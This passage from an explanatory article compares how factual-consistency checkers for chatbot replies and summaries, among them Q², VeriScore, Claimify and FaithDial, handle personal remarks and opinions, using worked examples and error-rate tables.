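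The guidelines treat an opinion differently when the article itself expresses it. Another sample article calls a prisoner's mistake "a phenomenal case of idiocy", and the guidelines rate the summary as fully attributable even though it repeats the phrase without saying whose opinion it is. They advise annotators to ask whether the source's writer would accept the summary as accurate. This writer presumably would, but the rugby reporter would have reason to object to the unattributed recommendation.

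### Eight replies, three scores

Suppose the source states that trams carried 48 million passengers this year and buses 45 million, and that the transport authority's chair called the result a triumph. A chatbot gives eight replies. In the last column, any reply with a checkable claim gets the verdict on that claim, following DialFact's approach to mixed replies.

| Reply | Ignore remarks | Count remarks as unsupported | Label remarks separately |
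| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trams carried 48 million passengers. | pass | pass | supported |
| Buses carried more passengers than trams. | fail | fail | unsupported |
| Hello! How can I help? | pass | fail | nothing to check |
| Trams beat buses this year, which I find encouraging. | pass | fail | supported |
| I took the tram this morning and loved it. | pass | fail | nothing to check |
| It's a shame that buses are still ahead of trams. | fail | fail | unsupported |
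| The authority's chair called the result a triumph. | pass | pass | supported |
| The result was a triumph. | pass | fail | nothing to check |
| **Score** | 6 of 8 (75%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 3 of 5 checkable replies (60%) |

The first column assumes a careful reader who notices that the sixth reply takes a false claim for granted. A checker that exempted this reply as an expression of regret would give a score of 7 out of 8, or 88%.

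Ten more greetings from the chatbot would raise the score to 89% if the checker ignored remarks, or lower it to 11% if the checker counted them as unsupported. If remarks had a separate label, the score would stay at 60%, because greetings wouldn't enter the calculation.

What a scheme's separate label covers matters as much as whether the scheme has one. BEGIN's label would set aside only the greeting, and all four replies that contain a personal remark or opinion would count as unsupported. The score would then be 2 of 7, or 29%, close to the strict rule's result.

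A chatbot developer learns most from two figures, the share of checkable replies that the source supports (here 60%) and the share of replies with nothing to check (here 3 of 8). The second figure helps the developer spot a system that avoids errors by rarely stating facts. For a summariser, the strict rule is the better default because a summary doesn't need opinions of its own. It is also the only one of the three rules under which "The result was a triumph" fails.

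## Separating factual claims from personal remarks

*TRUE* suggested removing the non-factual parts of a reply before scoring it. An example from Gupta and colleagues shows why this is appealing. In a crowdworker's reply, the speaker says they also listened to Them Crooked Vultures, another of Dave Grohl's groups, and adds, "It was not one of his best groups." The evidence names Grohl as the group's drummer and co-founder, so the human label is "supported". Of six checkers, four labeled the reply refuted, one labeled it as having too little information, and only one labeled it correctly. Gupta and colleagues attribute the errors to the words "not one of".

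Without the remarks, the reply is just "Dave Grohl was part of Them Crooked Vultures", which is much easier to check. But the fact is in the same sentence as the remark about listening to the band, so a filter has to remove only part of that sentence. It must cut enough to prevent the false alarm without also cutting the fact, which would then go unchecked.

### The pronoun filter in Q²

The filter in Q² drops any question that has "I" or "you" as its subject or contains "my" or "your". Because the filter applies to the questions and not to the reply, Q² can still check a factual claim that follows a personal phrase. In one example from Honovich and colleagues, a chatbot writes about giant pandas, "i do know that they are reliant on vulnerable species". Q² generates the question "What are they reliant on?", finds the answer "conservation" in the source, and correctly gives the question a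 score of 0.

The same design lets personal remarks through the filter. When a chatbot replied "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue", Q² generated the question "What is purple?" The filter kept this question because the word "my" is in the answer, not the question. The source describes purple as a colour between blue and red, which doesn't match "my favorite color". If this question scores 0 and the one about red and blue scores 1, the average is exactly 0.5, and the reply fails.

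Many opinions contain no such pronoun. One DialFact reply about the biathlon ends "It's a lot of fun!" A question such as "What is a lot of fun?" would pass the filter, but the source contains no answer to it.

The filter can also drop factual claims such as "You can ride the trams free on Sundays", because the natural question, "When can you ride the trams free?", has "you" as its subject. For "I remember that the trams opened in 1901", the result depends on whether the question-writing model produces "When did the trams open?", which the filter keeps, or "When do I remember the trams opening?", which it drops.

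### When no questions are left

Suppose the source is about tram passengers and the reply is "I love my new bike!" Q² might generate the questions "What do I love?" and "Who loves my new bike?", but the filter removes both. Q² then falls back on its entailment model, which gives the reply 0.5, a failing score.

Honovich and colleagues left some of the small talk out of the replies they labelled, and 6% to 8% of those replies had no valid questions, compared with about 20% of randomly sampled replies. The fallback therefore matters more in ordinary conversation than in the paper's accuracy test.

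Accepting replies that score 0.5 would let the remark about the bike pass, but it would also let through some invented facts. Honovich and colleagues give the example "he won an album of his own in 2015", which can leave Q² with no questions because "he" refers to someone named earlier in the conversation. If the source doesn't mention the album, this reply also scores 0.5. Q² needs to record whether it has no questions because the reply contains nothing to check or because it was unable to check the reply, since the two cases should be judged differently.

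### Detecting replies with nothing to check

Gupta and colleagues tested simple detectors for replies that contain no verifiable fact. The best one combines the number of words that a reply shares with the evidence and an entailment model's probability of "neutral". It was right 82.8% of the time. But calling every reply verifiable would have been right 88.2% of the time, because only 1,389 of the 11,809 test replies are non-verifiable.

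The detector's F1 for non-verifiable replies was only 39.1%. Together, this score and the detector's accuracy imply that it found a little under half of those replies, and that about two-thirds of the replies it flagged contained a fact. Used as a filter, it would have discarded roughly 1,300 factual replies to remove 650 personal ones.

Both signals also fail to separate invented facts from personal remarks, and more data wouldn't fix this. Like a personal remark, an invented fact shares few words with the evidence, which usually neither implies nor contradicts it. A filter built on these signals will therefore tend to drop the errors that the checker is supposed to find. Newer detectors also use retrieved text, including those in Li and Zubiaga (2025), *RAVE*, and *ContextClaim* (2026). Background text can help a detector recognise that a sentence is about a real event, but the detector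 shouldn't treat a lack of evidence as a sign that there is nothing to check.

People also disagree about which replies are verifiable. The agreement of 0.49 on DialFact is a value of Krippendorff's alpha, defined as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how often annotators disagree and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if they assigned the same mix of labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. If 11.8% of replies are non-verifiable, as in the test set, $D_e$ is 2 × 0.118 × 0.882 = 0.208. An alpha of 0.49 then means that two annotators disagree on about 10.6% of replies. That sounds low, but it is nearly as large as the whole non-verifiable class. When one annotator calls a reply non-verifiable, a second agrees only about 55% of the time.

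A person scored against another person's labels would therefore have an F1 of only about 55% on this class, so the detector's 39% is closer to human performance than it looks. Some sentences can't be classified without the source. "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time" is usually an opinion, but if the source is an article about a readers' poll, the sentence may be reporting the result.

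Practice helps people agree on which sentences contain factual claims. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had three annotators mark such sentences in chatbot answers. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. It was 0.86 for sentences where both annotators were confident.

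### Fact and opinion in news sentences

CheckThat!, a yearly competition, includes a task on separating subjective from objective sentences in news articles. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025), in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, tried several prompts on English sentences with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. The last two columns are calculated from their precision and recall:

| Prompt | Precision, subjective | Recall, subjective | Opinions missed | Objective sentences wrongly flagged |
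| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-line instruction | 0.32 | 0.67 | 33% | 48% |
| Detailed instructions | 0.46 | 0.56 | 44% | 22% |
| Detailed instructions and six examples | 0.69 | 0.60 | 40% | 9% |

A filter that used the one-line prompt and dropped every sentence labeled "subjective" would lose nearly half of the objective ones. With six examples in the prompt, it would lose only 9% of them, but 40% of the opinions would still reach the checker. The best systems in the 2025 competition had a macro-F1 of 0.81 in English and 0.85 in German, but only 0.51 in Greek, for which they had no training data.

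Even a perfect score on this task wouldn't solve the problem with chatbots, because the detailed instructions count a statement of emotion as *objective* if it reflects the author's own feelings and can't be fact-checked. "I loved the tram ride" could therefore reach the consistency metric. The instructions also count speculation as subjective, although a source can contradict a forecast. They handle quotations more usefully, since a sentence that only reports someone else's opinion counts as objective and stays in.

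### VeriScore

Newer methods use a language model to extract the claims that need checking and leave the rest. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) does this for long answers that mix facts with other material. The model reads one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace "he" with a name. It extracts only claims about a single event or state, with details such as the time and place, and ignores advice, fiction and subjective opinions. Another model then checks each claim against up to ten Google results.

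VeriScore extracts far more claims from non-fiction than from fiction, as it should, with 2.31 per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 from stories. Human raters preferred its claims to those of SAFE, an earlier method, 93% of the time. But the comparison favoured VeriScore because Song and colleagues, to save time and money, left out SAFE's last step, a relevance check that removes some of the claims. They did have a reason to distrust the check, since they found that it also removes verifiable claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeats this criticism.

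VeriScore still extracts some opinions as claims. One is that a man's "leadership and strategic acumen" produced a flawlessly executed field manoeuvre in the Philippines, and another is that Germany is keeping its competitive edge. Search results can't establish how much credit a leader deserves, so VeriScore counts such a claim as unsupported.

The final score is also lower for chatty replies because it combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with recall, which compares the number of supported claims with the median number of claims for that type of task. For everyday chatbot requests, the median was 11. A friendly reply with two correct facts has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/11, for a score of 0.31. A reply with no facts scores 0. A developer who only wants to check consistency should therefore use precision alone and label replies without claims separately.

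### Claimify

Claimify, the method that Metropolitansky and Larson introduced, can cut an opinion out of the middle of a sentence. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into sentences and attaches some of the surrounding text to each.
2. A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It can drop the sentence, keep it whole or rewrite it without the unverifiable parts.
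3. The model looks for ambiguity. If the context doesn't settle what the sentence means, Claimify drops the whole sentence.
4. The model breaks what is left into claims that make sense by themselves.

In one example, a sentence describes an explosion that can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds", up to 600 rotations per second. Claimify removes "mind blowing" and keeps the number.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured what each method keeps and loses by having GPT-4o split sentences into small pieces of information and label each one as verifiable or not. DnD is another method for splitting text into claims.

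| Method | Verifiable pieces kept | Unverifiable pieces left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore removes almost all of the unverifiable material but loses 44% of the facts. SAFE and DnD keep most of the facts but also most of the opinions. Raters strongly preferred VeriScore to SAFE, probably because an opinion in a list of claims is easier to notice than a missing fact.

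These figures probably overstate Claimify's performance. Its designers ran the test themselves, on a single set of 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. GPT-4o did the extraction, labelling and scoring, although the designers agreed with 97% of the coverage labels in a small manual check. They also excluded the 19% of sentences where GPT-4o and the human annotators disagreed about whether there was anything to verify, which are likely the hardest cases. Newer models may do better, though. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) already runs VeriScore and SAFE on GPT-5.4.

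Some methods miss facts because they limit how many claims they extract. The checker in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) extracts at most ten factual claims from an answer. If a 40-sentence answer has two claims per sentence, at least 70 of its 80 claims go unchecked. However, the extraction prompt usefully tells the model to copy claims exactly, even implausible ones, so that it doesn't correct an error before the check.

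### Verifiable against what?

VeriScore and Claimify are meant for checking text against the web, so they keep claims that evidence about the world could settle. A consistency metric instead needs to keep statements that the *source* could contradict. Suppose a hospital leaflet warns patients not to stop a medicine suddenly, and a summary tells them, "Stop taking it at once." Because this is advice, VeriScore is designed to ignore it and Claimify should treat it as unverifiable, so this dangerous error would never be checked against the leaflet.

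Forecasts and ambiguous sentences raise the same problem. Claimify dropped a sentence that cited CNN on solar power, partly because it was unclear whether CNN or the writer had made the forecast at the end. If CNN's article were the source, a checker could look there to see whether CNN had made the forecast.

Personal statements can also be checked if the metric compares them with the right text. *HalluDetect* (2025) describes a detector that wrongly flagged an email address because it wasn't in the knowledge base, although the user had given it earlier in the chat. Dropping every sentence that contains "your" would prevent this false alarm, but it would also let a wrong address pass. It is better to treat the conversation as part of the grounding text.

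Honovich and colleagues also tested Q² on statements about a speaker's own life, using a description of the speaker or an earlier remark as the source. They switched off the pronoun filter because they now wanted to check personal statements. Q² was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for a plain entailment model. As future work, they proposed sorting the parts of a reply into facts, persona and chit-chat, and checking each against its own source.

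### LLM judges on mixed replies

An LLM judge can separate factual claims from personal remarks and check the claims in a single prompt. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, has a judge determine whether a reply contains any facts or advice that depend on the user's situation. If so, the judge splits them into small units and checks each against the user's statements and the output of the chatbot's tools. The judge's instructions exempt sympathy and generic coping suggestions.

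The limited evidence on how well judges handle such replies is not encouraging. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, tested judges on replies from mental health chatbots, which mix facts, advice and reassurance. GPT-5 caught only 15% of the replies that people had marked as hallucinations, and only 15% of its flags were correct.

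The judges had no source to check against, so this test doesn't measure consistency. The task was also hard for people. After Hussain and colleagues removed the weakest annotators, the rest had an average F1 of 0.54, and licensed mental health providers (0.43) did worse than members of the public (0.67). The paper's own method reached 0.72, but apparently on a sample with equal numbers of good and bad replies, which makes a high F1 much easier to get. Even on that sample, a judge that catches 15% of the errors can't have an F1 above 0.27.

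### Training on dialogue

Another approach is to train the checker on conversations so that it can handle informal language. Gupta and colleagues made training examples from real dialogue by negating replies, swapping names and pairing replies with the wrong evidence. Their checker was right 69.2% of the time on DialFact when given the correct evidence. The next best, trained on Wikipedia claims rewritten in a conversational style, scored 63.5%. Both were among the four checkers that labelled the reply about Dave Grohl as refuted.

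Another option is to change what chatbots write. For *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), workers rewrote conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia to remove whatever the source didn't support. They edited 84.7% of the replies on the chatbot's side, and the share of faithful replies rose from 20.9% to 94.4%. In one conversation, the original speaker loves surfing, while the rewritten speaker explains that it can't surf because it is a bot and then gives some facts about surfing from the source.

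A model trained on the rewritten conversations hallucinated in 23.2% of its replies, according to human raters, compared with 55.8% for the same model trained on the originals. Raters also found it more engaging (2.33 against 1.72 on a scale from 1 to 4), even though the rewriting had removed the invented hobbies. On TopicalChat, another set of conversations, a model trained on FaithDial hallucinated less than one trained on TopicalChat itself, but raters found it less engaging.

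Dziri and colleagues also trained a checker on the original and rewritten replies. It was right 71.6% of the time on BEGIN, compared with 61.1% for a checker trained on MNLI. But FaithDial and BEGIN both count personal stories as unsupported, so the checker learned to reject such remarks rather than ignore them. It suits a developer who wants that strict rule, but it would add errors for one who follows the definition in *TRUE*.

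Rewriting replies doesn't remove every remark that could confuse a metric. FaithDial formally requires the source to imply the whole reply, but no encyclopedia sentence about surfing implies "I'm just your virtual bot". An entailment model could therefore reject FaithDial's own example of a good reply.

### A missed opinion or a dropped fact

A filter that misses an opinion causes a false alarm, which a reviewer can see and overrule, but a filter that drops a factual claim leaves any error in that claim unchecked and unnoticed.

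To compare the two, imagine 1,000 replies, each with one fact and one personal remark, where 100 of the facts are wrong. Assume that the checker judges facts perfectly but rejects every remark that reaches it. With the rates that Metropolitansky and Larson measured, and treating the filter's mistakes as independent, the results would be:

| Filter | Good replies rejected | Wrong facts let through |
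| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 900 | 0 |
| SAFE | 664 | 3 |
| Claimify | 101 | 11 |
| VeriScore | 28 | 43 |

Using Claimify instead of no filter avoids about 800 false alarms but misses 11 more errors, so it is better unless a missed error is more than 70 times as bad as a false alarm. Compared with Claimify, VeriScore avoids another 73 false alarms but misses about 32 more errors, so Claimify is better if a missed error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of the facts were wrong, that second threshold would rise to about 25, because there would be far fewer errors to miss.

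All the filters in the table run before the check. Running them afterward would avoid some of the losses. The checker would first judge every part of the reply, and the filter would then look only at the parts that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Supported facts would stay in the score, and contradicted statements would fail even if they looked like advice or opinion. The checker would therefore catch the summary that told patients to stop their medicine. An invented fact that the source never mentions could still go undetected if the filter mistook it for a remark.
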